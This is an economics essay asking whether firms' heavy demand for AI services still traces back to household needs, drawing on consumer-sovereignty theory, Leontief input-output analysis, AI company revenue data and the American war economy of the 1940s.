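# Consumer sovereignty as the link between corporate AI demand and household welfare

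## The claim that firms must in the end sell to households

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that consumers' spending decides what an economy produces. If people buy more bread and fewer candles, bakers hire and candle-makers close without anyone ordering them to. Some economists also use the phrase for an ideal against which real economies can be judged.

The idea that firms must ultimately sell to households is much older than artificial intelligence. The consumer-sovereignty argument applies it to AI, concluding that firms' requests to AI still track human needs. The argument responds to the worry that, because firms rather than individuals place most of the large requests for AI services, systems that work all day for companies might end up serving companies' purposes and lose touch with what people want.

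### Why firms place most of the requests

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might take the form of a large collection of services, rather than the single very capable agent with its own goals that many writers imagined at the time. Each service would do a bounded task on request, such as translating, designing circuits, writing software or helping to develop further services. If that picture is roughly right, the purposes AI serves come mostly from whoever makes the requests, so it matters a good deal who makes them.

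Businesses buy most AI services. These services perform tasks, and households usually buy finished products, rarely the individual tasks that go into them. When a family buys a loaf of bread, the sales forecasts, delivery routes, payroll and wheat contracts behind it have been handled by firms, which decide whether to use AI for that work. A firm also repeats the same task thousands of times, so a small saving on each one can justify a large contract. And it can pay for the service from revenue that the task helps to earn, whereas a household has to pay from its income.

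Economists call demand for an input "derived" when it exists only because there is demand for what the input helps to make. A trucking company, for example, doesn't want a route plan for its own sake. The whole argument starts from this idea, because if firms want AI only for the sake of what they sell, their demand for it may really come from their customers.

*Artificial Intelligence Enhances Consumer Sovereignty*, a Mises Institute opinion piece from about 2023, makes an optimistic version of the argument. It says that companies compete to apply AI to production, pricing, manufacturing and customer service in order to meet consumers' wants, so AI serves consumers. The evidence is thin. It includes a poll in which 73 percent of consumers saw potential for an impact on customer experience, which could be good or bad. A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on companies meaning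 well.

### The argument in four links

When a trucking company asks an AI service to plan tomorrow's routes, four things have to be true for that request to have a link to somebody's needs.

1. A firm's requests to AI serve its sales.
2. Its sales lead, directly or through other firms, to household purchases.
3. Households have the income to buy.
4. What households buy reflects what they need.

Link 1 depends on competition. A trucking company that pays for useless AI work has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and eventually it loses business. Managers buy plenty of things that do nothing for sales, but the argument holds as long as losses limit such spending. A more serious problem is that a request can help a firm compete for sales without making anyone better off. Two retailers may each pay for AI-written advertising to win the same customers from each other, and end up with the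 same sales as before and the added cost of the advertising.

For link 2, suppose the trucks carry flour to a bakery. The haulage and the flour are intermediate sales, meaning sales between businesses of things used up in production. If people stopped eating bread, the bakery would cancel its flour, the mill would cancel its trucks, and the trucking company would have no routes to plan. A chain might have a dozen steps, with a software firm selling to a logistics firm, which sells to a packaging firm, and so on, but length alone doesn't end its dependence on household demand.

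Link 3 is about purchasing power, which is what a household can buy with its income, savings and credit at current prices. The usual defence of this link is that firms supply purchasing power themselves by paying wages to employees and profits to owners, who then buy the bread.

Defenders of link 4 say that people know their own needs better than a planner would, and that they report those needs fairly honestly when they spend their own money. But a market responds only to effective demand, meaning wants backed by money, so a rich person's whim can outbid a poor person's urgent need. Even if all the other links hold, firms could respond very closely to household demand while giving some households far more weight than others.

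A government that relied on this argument to approve of heavy AI use by firms would need all four links to hold, at least across most of the economy. None looks obviously wrong. Link 2 probably sounds the most like a truism, but economists have argued over it the longest.

### Smith, Hutt and Rothbard

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", and thought the maxim too self-evident to need proof. In context the line is closer to a complaint than to a description of how economies work, though people often quote it as the latter. The passage, which Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* reprints, comes at the end of Smith's attack on mercantilism, the system of tariffs, bounties and monopolies by which governments favoured their own merchants and manufacturers. Smith argued that this system almost constantly sacrificed the consumer to the producer.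 He evidently believed that production ought to serve consumption, and also that a whole commercial system could fail to do it.

The phrase "consumers' sovereignty" came much later. William Harold Hutt, a London-born economist who spent most of his career at the University of Cape Town, used it in a manuscript he circulated privately in 1931 and gave it a chapter in his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. It is uncertain whether Hutt invented the phrase, according to Desmarais-Tremblay in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, but he certainly popularised it. It puzzled some early readers, including the reviewer for the *Economic Journal*, who admitted to not understanding it.

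The puzzlement is understandable, because Hutt's definition is more about politics than shopping. For Hutt, consumers are sovereign as long as they have not handed political institutions, for authoritarian use, the power they exercise by buying and refusing to buy. The idea draws on an existing comparison between markets and elections. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that in the market "every penny gives a right of vote". Hutt was writing in the 1930s, with fascism and Soviet communism in view, and he offered consumers' sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems, not as a finding about how well markets work. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, similarly reads Hutt as giving only passing attention to maximising consumers' welfare and as wanting consumers to have so much power mainly because it would make society more stable.

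Hutt therefore does not support link 4, since he did not think that people buy what is good for them. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Hutt believed that other people shape our tastes, deplored the taste of his own day, and doubted that persuasive advertising was socially useful. But he held that a liberal has to tolerate preferences he can't approve of. His contemporary Frederic Benham, who taught at the London School of Economics, was less worried about advertising. Benham argued in a popular textbook that consumers remain sovereign when advertisers persuade them, just as a monarch remains a monarch when slaves advise and cajole him.

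Hutt was less convincing on inequality. If pennies are votes, some people have far more votes than others. In a letter of 1932 Hutt set this aside as a "complication". He later argued that the goods poor people want often become cheaper to make as more people buy them, so the large number of poor buyers shifts production toward those goods. That seems plausible for cloth or bread, but much less so for housing in a crowded city.

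Hutt also allowed for a government buyer. He argued in 1941 that consumers in a total war want above all to win, so central planning towards victory does not violate their sovereignty. That may be right, but if a government can take over much of production while consumers remain sovereign, it is hard to say what would count as a loss of sovereignty.

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and fierce defender of free markets, thought the whole concept was slippery in this way. He makes the objection in the Mises Institute's *Professor Hutt and Consumers' Sovereignty*, a section of his treatise *Man, Economy, and State*. Critics had accused Hutt of ignoring what producers want. Hutt replied that a producer who wants something for its own sake, such as a worker who takes an afternoon off, is acting as a consumer. Rothbard accepts this as a definition, but points out that consumption then rules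 production whatever anybody does, so the statement doesn't help us understand an actual market. Hutt also treats consumers' sovereignty as something producers can violate, for example by holding back goods to push up the price. Rothbard objects that it can't be both true by definition and an ideal that people sometimes breach.

Rothbard held that each person is sovereign over himself and his property. The producer alone decides whether to sell or to leave his land, labour or machines idle. But if he wants money, he can get it only by selling something that others are willing to buy. So Rothbard rejected the term "consumer sovereignty" but accepted most of what link 2 asserts.

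Rothbard uses the word "serving" broadly. In a passage on cartels, he says that owners who band together to restrict output and raise prices can do so "only by serving the consumers", because every sale is voluntary and customers who really minded would stop buying. The Mises Institute piece on AI quotes these words in praise of consumer sovereignty, without mentioning that they come from a defence of monopoly pricing in a chapter written against that concept.

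This is the best reason to be precise about the four links. If "serving households" covers everything that anybody ever pays for, the consumer-sovereignty argument can't be wrong, so it offers no reassurance. For it to reassure, link 2 must mean purchases that households actually make, and link 4 must allow that people can buy things and still be in need.

### Alexander's version for an automated economy

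All of these writers assumed that people did the work and ran the firms. In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked what would happen if people did neither, in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He called the essay obviously speculative.

Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one group at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, another algorithm runs the company, and an automated fund owns it. Finally, Alexander replaces the mother, and the batteries power trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. At each step, a profit-seeking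 owner would have good reason to make the change. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, with mines, factories and perhaps spaceships, without being of use to anyone.

Having built this nightmare, Alexander tries to argue himself out of it, and the attempt is the clearest statement of link 2 for a world of automated firms. Start at a time when there are people and no corporations. The first corporations have to sell to people, since there is nobody else to sell to. The next ones can sell to those corporations, the ones after that to the second lot, and so on upwards. However tall the tower gets, it stands on people. A closed loop of firms that served only one another would have no one to pay for setting it up, unless it formed by accident or some very rich person wanted one. Ownership follows the same pattern. People put up the money for the first corporation, so however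 many corporations come to own each other, the last owners in line are human. (Alexander adds "is this right?" to that step.)

This account of where firms come from is hard to fault, but it explains less well what they do now. A firm that started out selling to people can later drop them for a customer who pays better. The account also starts with only people and corporations, leaving out governments, which buy a great deal.

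Alexander saw another weakness. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mining company from any human customer, and each layer is slightly off in serving the layer below it, the hundredth could be wildly off. For illustration, if each layer passes on 99 percent of what the one below wanted, about 37 percent of the original is left after a hundred layers. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent is left. These numbers are pessimistic because they assume that errors only pile up and that no customer ever complains, when in practice complaints can correct errors quickly. Still, Alexander had a real example. People were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms midway between New York and London, to profit from the time light takes to travel between the two financial markets. It is not obvious which human need that would serve. Alexander did not claim to know how much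 of an economy can consist of such projects.

The essay also describes a stranger possibility, in which the economy still depends on human buyers but output grows far faster than population. An enormous economy then ends up serving the same few billion people, and Alexander imagines it fetching them glacier water from Pluto. Links 1 to 3 could all hold in that future, but purchases would have lost most of their connection to needs.

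### Where the spending goes

It would help to know how much of an actual economy goes to households. National accounts give a first answer. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a period, and statisticians split it by type of buyer:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + (exports − imports)

Final demand consists of purchases that are not used up in making something else for sale. GDP counts a loaf of bread but not the flour separately, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour's value. The same is true of most of what a bakery spends on AI services, so a firm's demand for AI can be very large and hardly appear as a separate item in GDP.

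Investment here means spending on things used for future production, such as factories, chips and data centres, not buying shares. American statisticians also count newly built houses as investment, so part of investment directly serves households. Government purchases include schools, soldiers' pay and weapons, but not pensions, which count as consumption when pensioners spend them. Imports are subtracted because the other items include foreign goods. When a family buys an imported phone, consumption rises and net exports fall by the same amount.

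The shares below are for the third quarter of 2025. The consumption and private investment shares are calculated from the dollar amounts in the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of Gross Domestic Product*. The government share is from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*, and net exports are the remainder. The growth figures are for the third quarter of 2026, from Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate*.

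| Part of final demand | Share of US GDP, Q3 2025 | Percentage points of annualised growth, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 67.9% | 2.78 |
| Private investment | 17.4% | 3.74 |
| Government purchases | 17.3% | 0.97 |
| Net exports | −2.6% | −3.21 |

By the third quarter of 2026, the government share had risen slightly to 17.5 percent. Household consumption was running at $22.3 trillion a year, about 6 percent more than a year earlier in current dollars, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. Private investment was 17.7 percent of GDP in 2025, down from 18.6 percent in 2022, in the bureau's series.

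Households account for two thirds of final spending in the United States, which on its face supports link 2. But the other third is too large to ignore, and a category's share of growth can differ from its share of total spending. In the latest quarter, investment added more to growth than consumption did.

The share is also a poor measure of how well households are doing. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, consumption's share of American GDP rose from 74 percent in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932, in the depths of the Depression. It rose because investment fell even faster than household spending as GDP shrank sharply, not because households had become more powerful.

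Link 3 rests on a second piece of accounting, the circular flow. Money flows between firms and households, and whatever one person spends on output becomes someone else's wages, profit, interest or rent. Statisticians can therefore measure the economy by adding up either spending or income. The two totals should agree apart from measurement errors, and in practice they nearly do. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation and income at 4.4 percent.

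Two centuries ago, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that production creates its own market, because whoever makes and sells a thing acquires the means to buy another. He was responding to businessmen's complaint that making goods is easy but selling them is hard, in the chapter on markets in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (Econlib). Applied to AI, his argument suggests that an automated economy can never run short of customers, because every extra unit of output brings with it the income to buy it.

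The claim is true in one sense, because total income matches total output. But the accounts would also balance if a handful of owners received nearly all the income and spent it on more machines. Their balancing does not determine the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for work) or whether the people who receive the income will spend it on consumption. Money also leaves the loop between firms and households as saving, taxes and payments for imports, and returns as investment, government purchases and exports. In those cases, the buyer deciding what to produce may not be a household.

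### Three conditions under which a link may give way

The first danger to link 2, the step from a firm's sales to household purchases, is that some buyers are not households. When a government orders tanks, it is the final buyer, so the chain of sales that includes the steel, engines and software ends with the government. The chain would also fail to reach a household if firms sold only to one another in a circle, like the steel company and the robot company in one of Alexander's examples.

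Investment-driven output also weakens link 2, because it delays the sale to households. A firm that builds a chip factory expects to reach households eventually, through the products that use its chips. Until then the connection is a forecast, and firms can go on basing forecasts on other forecasts for years. Link 1 weakens too, because the firm's requests to AI now serve sales that it only hopes to make.

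Lost purchasing power breaks link 3. Firms may want to sell to households, and households may want the goods, but no sale takes place because the households have lost their income. It also damages link 4 when some people lose their income and others keep it, since purchases then follow the needs of those who can still pay. A hungry person with no money buys nothing from the bakery, so the trucking company doesn't plan any deliveries to meet that person's need.

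## Who buys from the AI companies, and how business sales trace back to households

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both now earn more from businesses than from individuals. If revenue is a fair guide to who makes the requests, the worry about corporate AI demand starts from a true premise. Its implications are less obvious, because businesses can use AI to produce goods and services that households eventually buy.

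### What each company earns from whom

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable. On October 26, 2026, the company filed an S-1, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and on November 2 it added third-quarter results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Metered usage, where customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, brought in $26.3 billion (79 percent), and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion (21 percent).

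Both the 79 percent and the 21 percent can include businesses and individuals. The 21 percent comes from subscriptions, which include team and enterprise plans as well as individual ones, and Anthropic does not separate them, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 points out in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. Individual subscriptions must therefore bring in less than 21 percent, possibly much less. Some of the 79 percent may come from individuals too, since a programmer working alone can buy metered access. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the share from business clients at 80 percent. That is plausible, but it measures something different from the 79 percent, and the two figures are close only by coincidence.

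In the year to the end of September, according to Sacra, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average was roughly $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that about 250 customers supplied at least $10 million each.

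Anthropic's accounts also cover people who use Claude for free, recording the cost of the computing power they use under sales and marketing. 极客公园 notes that the company hopes these users will start using Claude at work too.

OpenAI has not yet published a comparable filing, so its figures come from executives' remarks. It began 2026 with about 60 percent of revenue from consumers and 40 percent from businesses. On August 14 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, months earlier than the company had expected. In July alone, business revenue grew 32 percent and consumer revenue 20 percent, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, with more than half from businesses.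 The business share could be just over half or much higher, so individuals may still pay for nearly half of what OpenAI sells.

Advertising is also hard to classify as consumer or business revenue. OpenAI has signed up 100,000 advertisers to place ads in ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, describes this as a consumer-centric source of revenue, which is fair in that consumers see the ads, although firms pay for them.

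Neither company's revenue breakdown separates out governments. Anthropic's puts an agency that buys metered access on the same line as a bank. No single customer supplied more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but governments together could have.

### What businesses use the services for

Anthropic's customers spend most heavily on software development. In the third quarter, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each Enterprise plan user who didn't use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. 极客公园 reports that the top 5 percent of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. An agent uses far more computing than a conversation does because it reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and checks its own work, running the model again at each step.

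The other uses cover many kinds of office work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* lists customer support and internal data operations. Sacra describes analysts who use Claude to update financial models and lawyers who use it to check contracts against a firm's own rules. The accounting firm PwC reported cutting one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

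Some customers build the models into their own products. Spellbook, for instance, sells contract-review software that runs on other companies' models. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could therefore sell through Amazon to a legal software company, which sells to a law firm, which works for a landlord, and only the landlord sells to a household, by renting a flat to a family.

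### Leontief's method

The Russian-born American economist Wassily Leontief worked out in the 1930s how to follow chains like this one without walking along each of them. The method starts from a simple fact about any industry. Everything it makes goes either to other producers, who use it up, or to final buyers. For all industries at once:

x = Ax + f

Here x is the list of what each industry produces, and f is the list of what final buyers take from each. A is a table of recipes. Each entry gives the amount of one industry's output that another industry uses up to make one unit of its own. Ax is therefore the total of intermediate sales. Solving for x gives:

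x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The equation gives the output that every industry must produce to satisfy a given set of final purchases, including all the inputs, the inputs to the inputs, and so on. Because the equation is linear, f can be split into household purchases, investment and government purchases, and the equation solved for each part separately. The three answers add up to total output, with nothing left over. (Exports would make a fourth part, which the example below leaves out.)

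Suppose an economy has two industries, AI services and consumer goods. Making one unit of AI services uses up 0.2 units of AI services and 0.1 of consumer goods. Making one unit of consumer goods uses up 0.1 units of AI services and 0.3 of consumer goods. Households buy 10 units of AI services and 100 of goods. Investment takes 30 of AI services and no goods, and the government takes 5 and 10. Adding up the final purchases gives two equations:

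AI output = 0.2 × AI output + 0.1 × goods output + 45

Goods output = 0.1 × AI output + 0.3 × goods output + 110

The solution is an AI output of about 77 and a goods output of about 168. Tracing the supply chains shows that households matter to the AI industry, even though they account for little of its direct sales.

| Buyer | Direct purchases of AI services | Share of AI output | AI output traced to this buyer | Share of AI output |
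|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10 | 13% | 30.9 | 40% |
| Investment | 30 | 39% | 38.2 | 49% |
| Government | 5 | 6% | 8.2 | 11% |
| Firms, for use in production | 32.3 | 42% | none | none |

The household figure builds up in rounds. Households buy 10 units of AI services directly. Producing those services and the 100 units of goods households also buy takes another 12 units. Producing the inputs used in that round takes 5.5 more, and the next two rounds take 2.15 and 0.8. Later rounds quickly shrink toward zero, and the total is 30.9 units.

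In this sense, selling to businesses does not break link 2, the step from a firm's sales to household purchases. If households stopped buying AI services directly but still bought 100 units of goods, producing those goods would still require about 18 units of AI output. Anthropic could therefore lose every individual subscriber and some of its output would still go into goods that households buy.

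But the household share of AI output can fall without households losing anything. If investment in AI services doubled from 30 to 60, AI output would rise to about 115 and the household share would fall from 40 to 27 percent, while households would get exactly what they got before. The share would fall because someone else was buying more, which may matter a great deal for where the technology is heading.

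All the numbers in the example are invented. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes real tables of this kind, including "total requirements" tables, which are Leontief's inverse matrix calculated for the American economy. The most detailed version has a separate row for semiconductors but groups AI services with software, data processing and other computer services, so the tables have no AI figure to compare with the example's 40 percent.

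One can still reason about which way the true figure leans. If firms used AI evenly across everything they produce, the traced household share would come out close to households' share of final demand, which is about two thirds in the United States. But they use it heavily for software. When a bank writes a payments system that it will run for years, national accountants count the system as investment, so the AI work that went into it traces to investment as well. The same goes for research and development. That pushes the household share below two thirds, perhaps well below. The bank presumably hopes to serve depositors with its new system, but Leontief's basic method stops at the investment and doesn't follow it into later years. (The building of data centres raises the same difficulty on a far larger scale.)

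### Does the aim drift on the way up?

Tracing purchases shows that money connects an AI company to a household, but not that the company's work still suits the household after the request has passed through several firms. Scott Alexander raised this worry about a hundred layers of suppliers, each of which serves the one below it slightly wrong.

Leontief's rounds show how much output lies at each distance from the household. In the worked example, 27.5 of the 30.9 units lie within two steps. So if the firms in each layer pass on 95 percent of what their customers wanted, about 94 percent of what households wanted is preserved across all of the output, because so little of it lies many layers away.

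The real economy has many more than two industries, and some supply chains are long, but the long chains can't account for much of the total. Measured sales between American firms add up to somewhat less than GDP, so a dollar of final purchases leads to less than a dollar of intermediate sales, counting every layer of suppliers. If hundred-layer chains were common, intermediate sales would be many times larger.

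The loss at each layer therefore probably matters more than the number of layers. If every layer passed on only 60 percent of the aim, about 64 percent would survive in the same example, even though the chains are short. Losses that large aren't absurd, since a law firm that bills by the hour, for instance, doesn't want quite what its clients want.

The usual reply is that a supplier whose customers fail also fails. If the legal software is useless, law firms cancel it, the software company stops buying from Anthropic, and the error is corrected without anyone at Anthropic knowing what a tenant wants. This correction should happen quickly for AI, because so much of the revenue comes from customers who pay by use and can cut their bill this month. Franzen reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments, although the company itself owes payments for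 computing capacity for years ahead.

There are signs that the correction is happening. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies pushing back against the cost of AI. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and the sum is hard to believe, but accidentally spending even a tenth of it would be a clear failure of link 1, the claim that a firm's requests serve its sales, and one that a finance department would notice. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

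Market discipline works against AI suppliers whose customers lose money, but a supplier can still prosper when its customers make money without benefiting households. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Some of those breaches may have harmed nobody. But those customers were paying their bills, so market discipline gave Anthropic no reason to drop them.

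Alexander's example of floating trading platforms falls into the same gap. Light takes about 19 thousandths of a second to travel between New York and London, so a computer at the midpoint could receive news of a price change in either city after about nine thousandths and act on a mismatch before slower traders did. The platform's builder would be serving its customer, the trading firm, extremely well, and the firm would make money, mostly from people who traded a moment too late. No part of this chain would fail, so there would be no pressure to correct it.

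The platform needs only one builder and one buyer, though Alexander offered it as a sign of what a tall stack of firms might produce. Households might gain a little from prices that agree a hundredth of a second sooner, but it's hard to see how that could be worth millions of dollars. The trading firm would pay for the platform because whichever firm is first benefits. This problem comes from rivalry, which can arise as easily one step away from a household as a hundred steps away.

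### When firms buy AI to beat each other

Advertising is the clearest case. In the worked example, suppose the makers of consumer goods start using AI to win customers from each other, which raises their use of AI services from 0.1 to 0.2 units per unit of goods. The campaigns cancel out, and households still buy 10 units of AI services and 100 units of goods.

AI output rises from 77 units to 99. The part that traces to households rises from 31 units to 50, or from 40 percent of output to just over half. By Leontief's method, the AI industry now serves households more than before, although no household has received anything extra. The extra AI work is part of what it now takes to sell the goods, and either shoppers pay for it through higher prices or owners pay through lower profits.

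A high traced share can't settle the question in favour of the consumer-sovereignty argument, even if statisticians one day measure it exactly. The method can show how much AI work went into a loaf of bread, but not whether the loaf would have been worse without that work.

A rough test is what households would lose if all the rival firms stopped using AI for a task at once. If every haulage company gave up AI route planning, deliveries would take more fuel and time, and bread would cost more. But people would probably eat about as much bread as they do now without AI-written advertising from bakeries. Households would still lose something, since some advertising tells people about things they turn out to want. ChatGPT's 100,000 advertisers show that firms are willing to pay to reach its users, but that number doesn't measure how much of their spending informs people and how much goes to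 competing for the same customers.

Health insurance is a harder case. Sacra lists prior authorisation and claims appeals among the tasks that Claude could take on. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks an American insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. A hospital that uses AI to write better appeals will win more of them, and a patient who was wrongly refused treatment may get it. But the insurer can buy the same technology to answer the appeals. If both sides improve equally, the number of approvals could stay about the same while both pay for AI. It is unknown how much of the market works this way, and it would be a mistake to assume that most of it does. The PwC underwriting project, for example, looks like an ordinary gain in efficiency, provided that the decisions are as good as before.

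Rivalry among the AI companies can also help households, and some of it plainly benefits customers. OpenAI has cut its prices several times, and Forlini reports that software engineers are moving to its models as a result. Anthropic has responded with cuts and discounts, which by its estimate lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also says in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Most of these savings go first to businesses, which pass them on to households to the extent that they have to compete on price, so a family is more likely to benefit through its supermarket than through a local monopoly.

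The same rivalry also makes the AI companies customers for their own product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Some of that work will presumably lead to cheaper and better services, as earlier work did. But Anthropic would have a reason to do it even if every customer were content with the present models, because a competitor might do it first.

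## The American war economy of 1941–1945: selling to the government

The government was a minor buyer in the two-industry example, but in 1944 American governments, mainly the federal government, bought as much of the country's output as all American households did. Car factories switched to making weapons, and the state became their main customer. The wartime orders also had a clear end, so the episode shows whether firms went back to serving households afterward.

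The GDP shares below come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The saving rate, the percentage of after-tax income that people save, comes from the bureau's *Personal saving as a percentage of disposable personal income*. Real consumption, which is household spending adjusted for official price changes, comes from the bureau's *Real personal consumption expenditures (chain-type quantity index)*, rescaled here so that 1939 equals 100.

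| Year | Government purchases, share of GDP | Household consumption, share of GDP | Saving rate | Real consumption (1939 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 16.2% | 71.9% | 5.4% | 100 |
| 1940 | 15.1% | 69.3% | 6.8% | 105 |
| 1941 | 21.5% | 62.7% | 13.9% | 113 |
| 1942 | 39.4% | 53.6% | 26.2% | 110 |
| 1943 | 48.3% | 49.2% | 27.7% | 113 |
| 1944 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 27.9% | 116 |
| 1945 | 42.3% | 52.6% | 22.5% | 123 |
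| 1946 | 18.9% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 139 |
| 1947 | 16.0% | 64.8% | 6.3% | 141 |

The household share of GDP fell by a third between 1939 and 1944, yet on these figures households consumed more in 1944 than in 1939. Total output grew so much that consumption could rise even though most of the growth went to the war. The combined share of investment and net exports fell proportionally much more than the household share, from about 12 percent of GDP to 3 percent.

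### How the government became the main customer

The United States still had little or no rationing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, as Alexander Field notes in *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*. It had been rearming partly with unemployed workers. Rockoff's *From Plowshares to Swords* (1995) argues that these spare resources mattered during the build-up but relatively little once the country was fighting. By then the government needed factories that were already busy.

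A carmaker with full order books has little reason to risk making tanks. Before Pearl Harbor, car executives had resisted making a few weapons alongside their cars, arguing that partial conversion was inefficient. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) describes how the government removed the risk by offering cost-plus contracts, which cover a firm's costs and add a fee, and by letting firms write off war investments quickly. From the summer of 1941, the government also limited and then prohibited the production of cars, trucks, refrigerators and many other durable goods. According to *War, Pandemic, and Household Saving* (Brunet, 2021), the only new cars on sale between February 1942 and August 1945 were ones left in stock.

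War work paid well, which created a second problem. The economist J. W. Mason reports in *Guns and Ice Cream* that civilians' total wages and salaries were 170 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940, but the supply of things to buy had not grown nearly as much. If people had tried to spend all their earnings, prices would have risen sharply. The government therefore capped prices, and since people wanted more at those prices than the shops had, it rationed meat, shoes, sugar, coffee, petrol and many other goods.

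Rationing a single product mostly changed what people bought. They used honey instead of sugar and wore rayon instead of cotton. Brunet finds that real consumption of food and clothing grew during the war. But a car has few substitutes other than a car bought later. Spending on vehicles and parts fell 71 percent between 1940 and 1943, and spending on household appliances fell 63 percent.

The government took some of the unspent money in tax. Price Fishback writes in a VoxEU column that the number of households paying income tax rose sixfold, and that even families in poverty came to pay it. The government borrowed much of the rest. Employers deducted money from workers' pay to buy war bonds, which were interest-earning loans to the government. In June 1944 about 27.6 million workers and soldiers were taking part, and at the peak the deductions took 11 percent of participants' pay.

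So link 3, the claim that households have the income to buy, was stronger than it had been for a decade. But the government had interrupted link 2, the step from firms' sales to household purchases. Families wanted refrigerators and could afford them, but the government had barred firms from making them.

### Did living standards hold up?

By official estimates, real consumption fell by 2.4 percent in 1942 and then rose every year. In *Wartime Prosperity?*, Higgs (1992) disputes the conclusion of many historians that Americans had enjoyed plenty of civilian goods while also producing for the war.

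Higgs mainly disputed the price index. Under price controls, a shop can sell a thinner shirt at the old price, and a butcher can sell meat under the counter for more. Official statistics miss much of this, so households' extra spending looks like extra goods. Consumption spending per person rose 53 percent between 1939 and 1944. Higgs divided it by a price index that the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had corrected for hidden inflation. That index rose 50 percent, so real consumption per person in 1944 was only 2 percent above its 1939 level. It had been almost 9 percent above in 1941 and was still below that peak in 1945.

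The Friedman–Schwartz index covers the whole national product, including weapons, and Higgs admits that applying it to consumption alone is risky. He thinks it probably understates the rise in consumer prices, because weapons prices rose less than civilian ones. He also points to hardships that no price index would measure. The average working week in manufacturing lengthened from 38 to 45 hours, the rate of disabling injuries rose by more than 30 percent, and shoppers spent hours queueing or trading ration coupons.

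Fishback sides with Higgs, and even puts consumption per person below its 1940 level throughout the war, whereas Higgs's table shows it slightly above that level in 1945.

Mason takes the other side, relying on Rockoff's work. Rockoff agrees that the official figures understate inflation, but his preferred estimate still shows a modest rise in civilian consumption per person between 1940 and 1944. Counting physical goods avoids the price problem. Civilians bought about 5 percent more shoes a year in 1942–1944 than in 1941, and meat consumption rose from 142 pounds per person in 1940 to 154 in 1944. Butter consumption fell, but ice cream consumption rose, which explains Mason's title. However, a count of shoes doesn't measure whether they wore out sooner, and the figures for shoes and meat don't cover goods such as cars.

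The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Between 1940 and 1944, consumption per person rose by about 5 percent according to the official figures and fell by about 2 percent according to Higgs's. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to start from 1940 or from 1941, which was a much better year. Higgs thinks civilians were probably better off on average during the war than in the 1930s. Neither side claims that consumption collapsed, even though the government was taking almost half of GDP.

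The historian Harold Vatter objected to Higgs that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, so consumption per civilian rose faster than consumption per person. Higgs accepted the arithmetic but found it unsettling because, by that measure, civilians got richer by sending millions of men to places where civilian goods were useless to them.

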